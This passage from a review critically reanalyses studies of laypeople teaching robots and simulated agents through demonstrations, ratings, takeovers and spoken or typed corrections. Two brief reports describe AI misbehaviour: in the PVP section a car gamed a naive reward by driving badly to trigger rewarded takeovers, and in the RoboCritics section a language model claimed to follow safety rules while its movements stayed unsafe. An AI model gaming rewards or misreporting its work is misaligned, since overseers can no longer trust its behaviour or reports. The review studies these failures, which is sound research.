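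Zhu and colleagues don't report which group this person was in. If the car also scored 7 on the unseen tracks and the rest of its group averaged 40, including it would lower that group's average by 33/18, or about 1.8 points. InterPReT's advantage would grow from 8.1 to 9.9 if the person had used the baseline, or shrink to 6.3 if they had used InterPReT. With the extra variation, the smaller advantage would probably no longer be statistically significant. The researchers could resolve this by publishing the result with and without that car.

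### What the teachers thought of their cars

On the taught track, InterPReT teachers rated their cars at 5.35 on average and baseline teachers at 4.29 (p = 0.039). The median was 5 in both groups. In a random pair with one teacher from each group, the InterPReT teacher gave the higher rating about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. The result is borderline, since a t-test comparing the averages gives p = 0.05.

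Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that users recognised the better performance of the InterPReT cars. That reading is odd, because they also report that the two groups' cars performed equally well on that track. The teachers may have been responding to something the main speed figure doesn't measure. They were free to test from unusual starts, where the InterPReT cars had an advantage of 8.5, so some may have seen some of their car's robustness by watching it recover from a bad position. The InterPReT cars may also have driven more smoothly. In Zhu's earlier experiments, the structured policy stayed near the centre line while the ordinary network clipped a kerb.

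Another possible explanation is that writing instructions and reading a sensible summary made people more confident in the car, regardless of how it drove. The study can't rule this out because no group received the summary without the better policy.

The ratings may also depend on the teachers' own driving. The researchers hypothesized that users would "perceive InterPReT to perform better than them", which suggests that people compared the car with themselves. If they did, a gamer would be harder to impress, and all four frequent gamers were in the baseline group. If each had rated the car two points lower than a non-gamer would have, that alone would have lowered the baseline average by 8/17, or 0.47, which is almost half of the gap between the groups.

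The usability averages of 27.8 are even harder to interpret. They can't come from correctly calculated scores out of 100, which go up in steps of 2.5. The scores of 17 people would then add up to a multiple of 2.5, but the published averages, 27.765 and 27.824, imply totals of 472 and 473.

That leaves two explanations: either the final multiplication is missing or the negative statements were not reversed. The small spread points to the second. If only the multiplication were missing, the standard deviation of 2.9 would be about 7 on the 100-point scale, which is unusually narrow for individual scores. Without the reversal, totals bunch together because the positive and negative answers cancel out.

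Zhu and colleagues report a test showing that InterPReT is no less usable than the baseline (t = 0.059, p = 0.0235), but the two numbers don't match. A t of 0.059 is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, and its one-sided p-value would be about 0.5. To get 0.0235, the researchers would have had to allow InterPReT to be up to about 2.1 points worse, and they mention no such margin. The near-identical averages give no sign that instructions made teaching harder, but they are not good evidence that it was equally easy.

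### Did the teachers miss the robustness?

When teachers were asked about tracks they had not used, InterPReT teachers rated their cars 4.53 on average and baseline teachers rated theirs 3.94, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that users "cannot identify the key features" that let the InterPReT cars handle new tracks.

Teachers were asked to predict how the car would drive on tracks they had never seen, not to identify such features, and each teacher knew only one of the two systems. Both groups rated the car lower on unseen tracks than on the taught one, by 0.82 with InterPReT and 0.35 with the baseline. So teachers did not simply assume that a car that drove well for them would drive well anywhere.

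The groups' forecasts may still have differed, even though the gap was not statistically significant. It was 0.59 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 2.0. The 8.1-point difference between the cars is about 0.87 of a standard deviation, judging by the standard error in the researchers' model. The forecasts had a standard deviation of about 2, so if they had fully reflected the difference between the cars, the gap would have been 0.87 × 2, or about 1.7 points. The interval includes both 1.7 and zero, so the data are compatible with teachers noticing all of the difference or none of it.

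The reported test also contains a mistake, which the thesis repeats. Zhu and colleagues give t(14.16) = −0.979, where the number in brackets is the degrees of freedom, a measure of how much data the test uses. With two groups of 17, the degrees of freedom for this test must be between 16 and 32, so the published figure can't have come from all 34 answers. The published averages and standard deviations give a t of about 0.87 on 32 degrees of freedom, with p ≈ 0.39 instead of 0.34. Either way, the difference is not statistically significant.

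The larger problem is that the conclusion depends on a comparison nobody made. One gap between the groups was significant (1.06 points for the taught track) and the other was not (0.59 for unseen tracks), but it doesn't follow that the gaps differ from each other. The difference between them is only 0.47. Its standard error depends on r, the correlation between each teacher's two ratings, which the researchers don't report:

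SE² = (12.4 − 11.9r) / 17

The 12.4 is the sum of the four variances, one for each group's ratings of each kind of track. The 11.9r term accounts for the same people giving both ratings. We can calculate the result for any plausible correlation r.

| Correlation between a teacher's two ratings | Standard error | p-value for the difference of 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
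| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The difference would be statistically significant only if the correlation were above about 0.96, which would mean that people gave almost the same answer to both questions, apart from a constant shift. So there is no good evidence that teachers recognised InterPReT's advantage on one kind of track but missed it on the other.

A better test would check whether teachers with more robust cars gave higher forecasts. Zhu and colleagues collected a forecast and an unseen-track score for every teacher but did not report the correlation between the two.

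## What lay teachers achieve with demonstrations, ratings and corrections

The people who taught the racing cars combined driving with written instructions, and the researchers tested the cars on tracks that nobody had used for teaching. Tests of other teaching methods are usually easier. Some check only whether a robot can repeat a recorded movement, and others check whether it copes when an object moves a few centimetres. A success rate means little without a description of the test, the teachers and how much teaching they did.

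### Guiding a robot by hand or from a distance

A person can teach a robot arm a movement by guiding the arm by hand (kinesthetic teaching) or by steering it remotely. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared hand-guiding with two kinds of remote steering, one using a joystick and the other using hand gestures tracked by a sensor. Eight people recorded three tasks with each method, usually once for each arrangement of the equipment. Seven had never steered a robot by gesture, and five had never guided one by hand. The robot then replayed nearly every recording at least three times. The table gives the share of successful replays and the average length of a recording.

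| Task | Hand-guiding | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a peg into a bowl | 88%, 17 s | 99%, 26 s | 93%, 38 s |
| Touch a point with a probe | 83%, 20 s | 80%, 39 s | 72%, 42 s |
| Wrap a cable round a fixture | 58%, 24 s | 53%, 65 s | 49%, 75 s |

Hand-guiding was always the quickest, and all the participants called it the easiest. The joystick did 11 points better with the peg, but each method had only 16 peg recordings, so the gap is fewer than two recordings. Most failures came from slips of the grip, poor alignment or a missing last step, and few from misunderstanding the task. The robot repeated each movement in the arrangement where the person had recorded it, so these figures don't measure learning or what would happen if someone moved the peg.

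Li and colleagues trained policies on recordings from a single practised demonstrator. They tested each policy in 20 runs, half of them under conditions outside the range of the training data. Policies trained on hand-guided recordings were the best at opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but did poorly at pressing a sanitiser pump. The recordings include the arm's position but not how hard the person pushes, so a robot that returns to the recorded position may touch the pump without pressing it down.

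Adding recordings made with a virtual-reality controller to a small number of hand-guided ones raised success by 20% on average. The gain was smaller for the glass, where success was 70% with hand-guiding alone and 75% with the mixture, a difference of one run in 20.

The students in the same study also made recordings, but the researchers excluded those of the six non-experts from their analysis of data quality because the recordings were noisy and varied too much from person to person. A robot taught by laypeople would have to learn from this kind of data.

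### Drawing the movement

Physical demonstrations are slow partly because someone has to move the objects each time. *L2D2* (Mehta, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2025) lets people draw instead. The teacher sees a photograph of the robot's workspace on a tablet, draws the path the gripper should follow, and marks where it should turn, open or close. Software then edits the photograph to show the objects in new places, and the teacher draws again. A drawing is flat and can't show how objects respond to the robot, so the system also needs a few physical demonstrations to correct its depth estimates and refine the policy.

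Twelve people who had never used the drawing systems tried L2D2, two earlier drawing systems and a joystick, with five minutes' practice on each. The tasks were putting a block in a bin and scooping from a bowl. For each task, participants gave five demonstrations when using the joystick alone, and four drawings plus one joystick demonstration when using L2D2. Drawing took significantly less time, and eight of the 12 preferred it to the joystick.

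The researchers conclude that people could teach the robot effectively after five minutes' practice. However, for each task and method, they trained one policy on all 12 participants' combined demonstrations, 60 in total. A policy trained on one person's five demonstrations might have performed much worse.

They tested each policy on ten arrangements of the objects and gave partial credit for completing part of the task. L2D2 beat the other drawing systems and did not differ significantly from the joystick. This is weak evidence that drawings are as good as joystick demonstrations, because each method had only one policy, run ten times. All ten arrangements used the same objects on the same table, so they test robustness to new positions but not to a new setting.

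### A robot that chooses its next lesson

Teachers often choose poor examples even when they can perform the task. Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, had a simulated robot arm choose which demonstrations to request. The arm had to push a cube around an obstacle to a goal. After one full demonstration, their algorithm requested demonstrations that started near the goal, then progressively further away. The comparison algorithm, EARLY, requested demonstrations where its predictions were most uncertain.

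The 26 participants were a mixed group, since ten had extensive experience of machine learning and eight had none. Each person taught in four stages, giving ten successful demonstrations in each:

1. They chose the starting positions themselves.
2. The algorithm chose the starting positions.
3. They chose again, for the same task.
4. They chose for a harder task with a second obstacle.

During the second stage, people guided by the easy-to-hard algorithm took less than half as long as the EARLY group, and typically had five failed attempts instead of 11. The robots they taught in the third stage had a median success rate of 90%, compared with 0% for the EARLY group's robots. On the harder task, the medians were 45% and 0%. Hou and colleagues conclude that their algorithm makes people better teachers, and that the skill carries over to a new task.

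But the two groups' demonstrations were used to train different learning algorithms. In a separate experiment where both algorithms learned from an expert's demonstrations, the new one reached 100% on the first task and over 90% on the harder one, while EARLY reached about 40% on both. Much of the gap between the groups may therefore come from the algorithms rather than the teaching.

The change from the first stage to the third is better evidence, because each person's demonstrations went to the same algorithm both times. The median improvement was 15 percentage points with the new algorithm and zero with EARLY. The 15-point improvement suggests that most of the eventual 90% predated the guidance, and practice with the joystick may explain some of the improvement. EARLY failed with almost everyone's demonstrations, so its results could hardly show any improvement in the teaching.

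Nobody taught the harder task before receiving guidance, so the guidance's contribution to the 45% is unknown. Training one algorithm on both groups' demonstrations would be a fairer test. There is some direct evidence that the guidance changed how people taught. Seven of the 13 people in the new algorithm's group said they adapted their strategy, moving from easy starting positions to hard ones.

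### Ratings and comparisons

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 20 non-experts taught simulated bodies to move. Seven taught a "cheetah" to run, seven taught a swimmer, and six taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes on each of two methods, in random order. In one, they marked clips of one or two seconds as good or bad, and in the other, they picked the better of two clips. The computer learned to predict these judgements, and the agent practised to raise its predicted score and kept practising after the person had left.

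Some people mark more generously than others, and the rating method allows for this. If a teacher marks 70 clips out of 100 as bad, the program sets the boundary between bad and good just above the 70 clips with the lowest predicted scores.

People gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, which came to roughly 420 ratings or 260 comparisons in a session. They found rating less demanding and felt more successful at it, though they liked both methods equally. Agents that learned from ratings did about as well as those that learned from comparisons on the cheetah task, and better on the swimmer task.

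One of the researchers also taught the cheetah and the swimmer, and those agents outperformed the non-experts' agents with both methods. This shows better teaching was possible, but the researcher taught each agent only once, too little to estimate the usual gap between experts and laypeople.

One of the seven cheetah teachers failed badly with ratings: the agent's final score was below −10, while most of the others passed 20. White and colleagues suggest that this person may not have understood the task, and they also report averages for only the three best teachers. Those averages may help compare the two methods when teaching goes well, but they leave out the failures that matter most for judging whether laypeople can teach. One failure in seven is compatible with a true failure rate from under 1% to nearly 60%. All the agents were scored in the simulated world where they had practised.

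### Teachers who mark the same failure differently

Adjusting for how generous or strict each teacher is doesn't help when teachers disagree about which failure is worse. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people scored a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. From 12 cards, the robot had to pick the only three that formed a "set", meaning that each of four features (number, shape, colour and fill) was either the same on all three or different on all three.

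A wrong answer can be nearly right in two ways. It can include cards from the solution, or it can satisfy the rule on most of the features. The researchers fitted each person's scores with the equation

score = a + b × (cards from the solution) + d × (features that satisfy the rule).

Two invented teachers show how much people can differ. The first uses 2 + 2.5 × cards, and the second uses 2 + 2 × features.

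| The robot's wrong answer | First teacher | Second teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Two cards from the solution, no features right | 7 | 2 |
| No cards from the solution, three features right | 2 | 8 |

The equation explained 84% of the variation in a typical real participant's scores. The number of cards and the number of features both had a significant effect for 20 of the 36 participants, while only the number of cards did for nine and only the number of features for seven.

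The robot followed a script and learned nothing during the sessions. Afterwards, the researchers used each person's equation to score many more answers and trained simulated learners on the results. The ways of scoring were reasonable, but some produced significantly better learners than others. Familiarity with machine learning, AI or the game made no significant difference, so screening participants for expertise would not have identified the most effective teachers.

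### Taking over when the agent goes wrong

A teacher who corrects an agent while it works can concentrate on the situations the agent handles badly. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) had people watch a simulated car learn to drive through traffic and press a button to take over whenever they disliked what it was doing.

The method, PVP, gives every action in every situation a value, and the car chooses the action with the highest value. At each takeover, training pushes the value of the person's action towards +1 and the value of the car's intended action towards −1. Elsewhere, training moves an action's value towards a fixed fraction of the highest value available in the next situation. If that fraction is 0.9, an action that leads to a situation where the best action has a value of 1 gets 0.9, and the action before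 it gets 0.81. A few takeovers can therefore affect many decisions in which the person never intervened.

In a simpler scheme, the researchers gave the car a reward of +1 for each human action during a takeover. This failed because the car learned to drive badly all the time, since bad driving led to takeovers and therefore to rewards.

The cars learned in 50 road scenes, and the researchers tested them in 50 others. They compared PVP with plain copying of recorded driving and with three other ways of learning from takeovers: HG-DAgger, IWR and HACO. HG-DAgger copies only what the person did while in control, and IWR gives those actions extra weight. HACO is an earlier method from the same research group.

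| Method | Steps driven by a person | Success in unseen scenes | Users' performance rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded driving | 30,000 | 7% | Not asked |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 5% | 2.2 |
| HACO | 19,200 | 14% | 3.3 |
| IWR | 35,800 | 47% | 3.7 |
| PVP | 14,600 | 86% | 4.8 |

The recorded human driving succeeded 97% of the time, but a car trained to copy it succeeded only 7% of the time. PVP did far better with half as much human driving, although its car also learned from about 25,000 steps of its own driving. The results for HG-DAgger, HACO and IWR appear to come from one training run each. The researchers reported scores only for the best saved version of each agent, so every score is probably somewhat too high.

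The four takeover methods ranked in the same order in users' ratings as in the tests in unseen scenes. These users had more evidence than the racing-car teachers, who saw their car on only one track. They had watched for mistakes in many different scenes, for up to an hour per experiment. The differences between the methods were also very large, and the rating question covered how quickly the agent learned as well as how well it drove.

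Only five people took part, all students with a driving licence and experience of video games. Each had to complete at least ten successful drives before teaching, so the results show what capable drivers can teach. The researchers don't report whether any participant knew machine learning.

### Corrections that make a robot worse

Smith and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real robot arm with 14 people who had little experience with robots. Policies trained on these people's corrections never completed the whole almond-scooping task. The corrections made the robot worse, whether participants started from the original policy or from one that experts had already improved.

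The researchers' own method, BlenDAgger, combines the person's command with the robot's:

movement = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command.

The computer lowers α when the person pushes harder, when the two commands point in different directions, or when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation. α averaged 0.57 during the participants' corrections. At that value, if the person commands 10 mm to the left and the robot commands no movement, the arm moves 4.3 mm to the left. Blending therefore weakens both clumsy and good corrections.

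Blended corrections from novices improved the robot on both tasks from both starting policies, and beat standard corrections in three of the four comparisons. The robot improved more when two of the researchers gave the corrections. After five rounds of the researchers' corrections, it succeeded at the almond task 50% of the time with blending and 15% without it. It put a can in a cupboard successfully 70% of the time with blending and 40% without it.

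The novices and experts differed in more than skill. The experts were the researchers, who used a virtual-reality controller and had more rounds in which to correct the results of earlier corrections. The novices used a desktop device that the researchers thought easier to learn. The tests varied the positions of the can, the cupboard door and the almond bin, but only within the ranges used in training.

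### Choosing between correcting and rating

Most of these systems accept only one or two kinds of feedback. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) examined which kinds people choose when they have a choice. In an online study, they showed 62 people six videos of a robot arm making a salad. Two videos showed successes. In the other four, the robot missed a cup of tomatoes, spilled onion, poured from an empty cup, or added dishwasher pods to the bowl.

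For each video, 32 of the participants could rate the robot as good or bad, or give instructions such as "move left" or "close gripper". They mostly rated successes and gave instructions after errors. They also marked a shorter stretch of video when the robot made an error, which would help a learner locate the problem.

The dishwasher pods were an exception. People judged this error the most serious, but they were more likely to answer it with a simple "bad" than they were with other errors. One participant explained that the problem was "not about movements, more like not knowing a concept". People couldn't use any of the available instructions to tell the robot that the pods were inedible. PVP would have a similar problem, because people can teach it only by driving, and it treats the absence of a takeover as approval.

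The other 30 participants typed whatever they liked. They wrote more about errors than about successes, but many described what had gone wrong without saying how to fix it. No robot learned from this feedback, so the study shows what people want to express but not whether it would help.

### Training the teacher

Researchers can also try to improve the teacher. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard asked 20 novices to teach a robot arm by scoring eight of its movements with a slider. All of them practised teaching the arm to reach a point, but only half saw a second bar on the screen showing the ideal score as they practised. The researchers tested both groups before and after practice on that task and on one they had not practised, teaching the arm to reach a line.

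According to the published summary, guidance improved robot learning by 89% on the practised skill and by 70% on unpractised ones. These percentages are how much the error in the robot's path fell within the guided group from before guidance to after it. The error is the average distance between the robot's path and the path it would have followed after ideal scores, over 100 one-second runs from random starting positions. For example, an error of 20 mm before guidance would fall to 2.2 mm on the practised skill and 6 mm on unpractised ones.

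| Skill | Reduction in scoring error | Reduction in path error |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point (practised) | 83% (p < 0.001) | 89% (p = 0.013) |
| Reaching a line (not practised) | 64% (p < 0.001) | 70% (p = 0.27) |

The 70% could easily be due to chance, and it comes from a single unpractised skill. Neither figure is a success rate or compares the guided group with the unguided one. The unguided group did not improve significantly, but the researchers don't report a direct test of whether the guided group improved more.

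The ideal scores follow a rule that few people would guess. For reaching a point, the score is

−0.01 × (distance from the target² + length of the movement²),

with both lengths in millimetres and the distance measured before the movement. If the arm is 30 mm away and moves straight onto the target, it scores −0.01 × (900 + 900) = −18. If it stays where it is, it scores −9. A novice would naturally give the first movement the higher mark. The rule still favours reaching the target in the long run, because the penalty for distance applies again at every step, while the penalty for a large movement encourages smooth motion.

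The novices therefore scored poorly at the start partly because their ordinary judgement didn't match what the algorithm required. They learned the rule from guidance and applied it fairly well to the line, where no one had shown them the answers. It's less clear that the robot benefited. The researchers point out that several policies earn the same total score when the target is a line, which makes path error a less sensitive measure of the teaching.

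### Which agents faced a new environment

The table covers the studies in which an agent learned from people's teaching, plus the racing-car study for comparison. It leaves out the salad and card-game studies because their participants did not train an agent directly.

| Study | Were the agents' teachers laypeople? | Did the tests use unseen environments? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanc and colleagues | Mostly new to the methods | No, the robot replayed recordings | No |
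| Li and colleagues | No, one practised demonstrator | Partly, in half the runs | No |
| Mehta and colleagues | New to drawing systems, with their data combined | No, only new object positions | No |
| Hou and colleagues | Some, in a mixed group | No, and people taught the second task afresh | No |
| White and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Peng and colleagues | Unclear, five licensed drivers who played video games | Yes, 50 new road scenes | Possibly |
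| Smith and colleagues | Yes | No, only new object positions | No |
| *Training People to Reward Robots* | Yes | No, only new starting positions | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Mostly, 29 of 34 | Yes, ten new tracks | Yes |

These results support the claim that laypeople can teach an agent a narrow task in a familiar setting, provided the system tolerates their mistakes. They don't show whether such agents are generally robust or fragile, because only two studies tested them in a new setting, both using simulated driving. Nor do they show which teaching method works best for laypeople, since the tasks, the amount of teaching and the definitions of success all differ between studies. Where agents learned in simulation, researchers who kept the trained policies could fill some of these gaps by running the same agents in new environments, without recruiting more participants.

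## Correcting agents in words

People can use typed or spoken corrections to tell a robot things that they can't convey with a rating or a movement command, such as that dishwasher pods don't belong in a salad. A correction's effect, and how many later situations it applies to, depend on which part of the agent it changes.

Suppose a person tells a robot carrying coffee, "Keep away from my laptop." The robot's designers could have this instruction change any of four things.

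| What the words change | What happens | How far the change reaches |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | One step of the route now goes round the laptop | This job only |
| The program | A new line of code sends the arm round that spot | Every run of the program, even after someone moves the laptop |
| The reward | The robot's scoring of possible movements now counts distance from laptops | Every task that uses the same scoring |
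| Stored instructions | A language model reads the sentence before each job | Every later job in which the model applies it correctly |

A correction that applies more widely is not always better, because a mistaken change to the reward can affect tasks the person was not thinking about, while a clumsy edit to one plan lasts only as long as that plan.

### Changing what a robot takes into account

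A robot that plans by reward gives each possible movement a score and picks the highest. The score is usually a weighted sum:

score = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

A feature is something the robot can measure, such as the cup's distance from the laptop, and its weight is how much that feature matters. If the robot's features don't include distance from the laptop, no choice of weights can make it avoid laptops in general.

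*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that uses a language model to edit the list of features. It can add a missing feature, broaden one that is too narrow, or remove one that doesn't matter. Demonstrations then set the features' weights. The paper illustrates the three edits with a sequence of five corrections.

| What is on the table | The person's correction | Edit to the list |
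|---|---|---|
| A bowl | "Go near the bowl" (a mistake) | Adds closeness to the bowl |
| A bowl and a laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Adds distance from the laptop |
| The bowl, overlapping the laptop | "Ignore the bowl now" | Removes the bowl |
| A phone, overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None |
| The phone alone | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Broadens "laptop" to all electronic devices |

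The first correction makes the robot worse, but the harm appears only in the third row, where the robot moves the cup towards the bowl and therefore towards the laptop. In the fourth row, the phone is not on the robot's list, but the robot still moves correctly because keeping the cup away from the laptop also keeps it away from the phone, so the person has no reason to complain until someone removes the laptop.

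In simulation, the researchers compared FLEX with three other systems: one that only adds features, one that starts with a long list and only removes them, and one that has a language model rewrite the whole list. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible movement) to 1 (the best), the add-only system scored 1.00 when a feature was missing but 0.59 when one needed broadening. FLEX scored at least 0.91 in all seven kinds of case. Over sequences of five corrections, FLEX learned the intended preference after one or two and kept it. The other systems got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they gathered *spurious features*, which are irrelevant to what the person wants but still influence the robot. The researchers tested each list on all five arrangements of objects, including ones that came later in the sequence, so the test went beyond the corrected case, though it used similar objects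 on the same table.

Twelve people from a university, five of them new to robots, then typed their own corrections for FLEX, the add-only system and the remove-only system. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only system for task performance (p = 0.035) and for leaving alone what they had not meant to change (p = 0.047). So people can notice when a system mishandles their corrections. However, these participants could replay a recording of the correct movement next to the robot's own, which someone correcting a robot at home could not do.

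Participants watched a simulated arm because some of the rival systems moved erratically. The researchers later combined the participants' words with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again kept its score while the others' scores fell. The participants' words determined which features mattered and the experts' demonstrations determined how much, so the study doesn't show that a layperson could specify both.

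FLEX's language model also got 8.6% of additions, 5.7% of broadenings and 3.8% of removals wrong in separate tests. If these errors are independent, about 17% of corrections would contain at least one error, as would about 61% of five-correction sequences. Many of the errors may be harmless, since FLEX's scores stayed high. The harder problem is that broadening "laptop" to "electronic devices" requires a guess about why the person made the correction. The researchers acknowledge that such guesses fail when a preference is personal or unusual.

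### Words and a nudge together

FLEX uses words only to choose features, so it ignores the "even further" in "stay even further away from the laptop". QuickLAP, the system in which people steer and speak at the same time, uses words to change the weights as well. For each feature, Abi Nader and colleagues calculate

change in weight = (s × n + w) / (c × s + 1)

- n is how much the person's nudge changed the feature.
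- w is the change in weight that the words suggest, as estimated by a language model.
- s is the uncertainty about that estimate, which is large when the words are vague.
- c is how firmly the system holds the current weight, which is large for features the words don't concern.

Suppose a driver steers away from a traffic cone, which changes two features, distance from the cone and position in the lane, by 0.5 each. This number and those below are invented.

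| Feature and words | s | c | w | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the cone, after "Stay away from the cone" | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | (0.05 + 2) / 1.1 = 1.86 |
| Distance from the cone, after "Be careful" | 10 | 1 | 2 | (5 + 2) / 11 = 0.64 |
| Position in the lane, which the words don't concern | 10 | 100 | 0 | 5 / 1,001 = 0.005 |

The words largely determine the change if they are clear, but the nudge has more influence if they are vague. If the car has to leave its lane to avoid a cone, the last row prevents it from concluding that the driver dislikes staying in lane.

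This balance matters more for laypeople than for experts. In the pilot study with experts, learning from words alone worked about as well as learning from words and nudges together. For the non-experts in the main study, the combination brought the weights significantly closer to the intended ones than either words alone (p = 0.015) or nudges alone (p = 0.040). The non-experts often spoke indirectly, using phrases such as "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one feature. One participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it, and another said "coin" instead of "cone". The combined system handled both errors, but two cases are too few to show how reliably it would do so.

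Participants ranked the combination above both alternatives and found it easier to understand than nudges alone. They did not find it significantly easier to use or more predictable. The study's error score compares learned weights with intended ones, so it does not test generalization to unfamiliar roads, though in principle better weights should help on any road with the same features.

### Questions from the robot

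A person can correct only what they notice, so some researchers have the robot identify what the demonstrations left unclear. Suppose someone demonstrates three times how to carry a cup past a laptop. The cup tilts by 1, 2 and 1 degrees, and passes the laptop at distances of 10, 45 and 25 cm. The tilt varies little, which suggests the person was controlling it. The large variation in distance could mean the person doesn't care how close the cup gets to the laptop, or that they were too busy watching the cup.

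*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a system that looks for features a teacher may have neglected. It compares how much a feature varies across the teacher's demonstrations with how much it varies across simulated ones, some of which control the feature and some of which ignore it. The system then names the doubtful feature in a sentence and asks for new demonstrations, which the teacher gives by guiding the robot's arm rather than in words.

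Twelve people with moderate experience of robots gave new demonstrations under three conditions: after a plain request, after watching the robot's current movement, or after hearing which feature was in doubt. The researchers chose that feature, so the study tests how much a correct question helps, not whether the system can find one. They measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range from worst to best.

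| Condition | Average change in score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | −0.018 | 2 |
| Watching the robot's movement | −0.016 | 5 |
| Hearing the doubtful feature | +0.021 | 5 |

The advantage of naming the feature was statistically significant, but it amounted to only about 4% of the range. It also depended on how the learning algorithm used the new demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, the algorithm gave the demonstrations more weight for that feature and less for the others. Without this adjustment, the named-feature condition scored −0.017, about the same as the other two. With the adjustment applied to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving the algorithm the named feature, and it is unclear how much came from better teaching.

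The robot's sentence was also ambiguous. When asked to focus on distance to the laptop, some people kept the cup as far away as possible, while others brought it closer to show a safe working distance. The average distance hardly changed. A more specific question, such as "How close may I come to the laptop?", might have avoided the ambiguity.

In the other two conditions, the robot performed slightly worse on average with the extra demonstrations than without them. Seven of the 12 people still preferred one of those conditions. They couldn't notice the decline because the study gave them no feedback on what the robot had learned. The study used the same objects throughout, so it didn't test generalization to other objects.

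### Rewriting the program

People can also describe a task and let a language model write the robot's program, then ask for changes. A layperson usually can't judge the code, so *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) adds five automated checks based on robotics expertise. The checks run the program in simulation and flag excessive speed, collisions, use of too much space, fast movements with the gripper pointing forwards, and places where the arm could pinch someone's hand. Each warning has a "Fix" button that sends the language model an explanation and a request for a revised program.

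Eighteen people aged 19 to 68 programmed a robot arm for three tasks, nine of them with the checks and nine without. Participants did not have to be new to robots or programming. The researchers scored each program from 0 to 10, giving up to two points for each check.

| Task | With checks | Without checks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.8 | 5.6 | 0.026 |
| Sorting apples | 6.7 | 5.4 | 0.027 |
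| Preparing breakfast | 5.6 | 3.9 | 0.22 |

Neither of the first two results would remain significant after a standard correction for three tests. The scoring also favours the group with the checks, because the same five checks produced both the advice and the marks. None of the checks tests whether the robot completed its task, so a robot that hardly moved could score close to 10. Some automatic fixes did make the program so cautious that it no longer completed the task, and one participant described the robot as "stuck trying not to hit the object".

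Although program quality differed between the two groups, their ratings of usability, workload and satisfaction did not differ significantly. With only nine people per group, this is weak evidence that the checks put no extra burden on users. In interviews, some participants liked the buttons, but others wanted to type their own changes to control how far a fix went. One admitted to pressing the button without analysing the result, assuming that fixed code would work. Someone who corrects a program this way is unlikely to notice when a fix makes the program worse.

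Before the user study, Kim and colleagues tried a simpler approach that resembles a stored instruction. They put the rules in the language model's prompt and told it to revise any program that might break them. Its programs averaged 6.3 over three tasks, compared with 7.7 when the separate checks examined the robot's movements. The model often wrote that it had followed a rule, for instance by reducing speed, but the resulting movement was still unsafe.

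A person who types "move slowly" and reads a reassuring reply therefore can't be sure that anything has changed. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) argue that people need a way to verify that an agent has understood their goals and feedback. Testing the corrected program gives better evidence than the agent's description of it, as it did for the teachers who gave written instructions to the racing cars.

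### Skills that outlast the conversation

A correction to a program is normally lost when the person starts a new one. *SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026) is designed to reuse parts of successful programs in later ones. One language model writes a program from basic actions such as grasping and releasing an object. A second model checks whether the program meets the request and sends it back with comments if it doesn't. An algorithm then searches the accepted programs for repeated sequences and saves them as new skills, such as handing an object to the user.

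Twelve people with little or no experience in robotics or programming controlled a simulated care robot with this system and with a baseline that had only the first model. They could send as many prompts as they liked.

| Task | Successes out of 12, baseline → new | Average prompts, baseline → new | Average time, baseline → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging objects | 6 → 11 | 5.8 → 1.9 | 6:09 → 3:20 |
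| Preparing a meal | 11 → 11 | 8.2 → 3.2 | 6:10 → 3:59 |
| Feeding a person | 9 → 8 | 6.6 → 3.5 | 3:48 → 4:16 |

The clearest benefit is that people needed fewer prompts. The rise from 6 to 11 successes is less certain, because an exact test would give p = 0.06 even if nobody succeeded only with the baseline. Participants also got better at using the baseline. At first they asked it to swap two objects, which it often couldn't do, but they learned to give it one small step at a time. On the feeding task they often needed to make small adjustments at the end, and the new system's slower responses outweighed the benefit of its better planning.

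Eleven of the 12 participants preferred the new system, which would be very unlikely if they had chosen at random. Its average usability score was 72.1 out of 100, compared with 61.4 for the baseline, but neither this difference nor those in the other ratings were statistically significant.

Tests without human participants suggest that most of the improvement came from the second model's checks. On feeding requests with several steps, the checks raised success from 2% to 98%. The saved skills mainly made programs shorter. On requests about spatial relations, such as moving one object to the left of another, adding saved skills to the checks reduced success from 76% to 40%, though results varied widely.

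Saved skills could also spread mistakes. The system keeps a program once the second model has approved it, whether or not the user is happy with the result. A later skill could therefore include a sequence that the user had to correct right away. Woods and Seifi did not test how often this happens. Participants did all three tasks in the same simulated scene, so the user study also does not show whether the skills would work elsewhere.

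### Editing the plan for an everyday task

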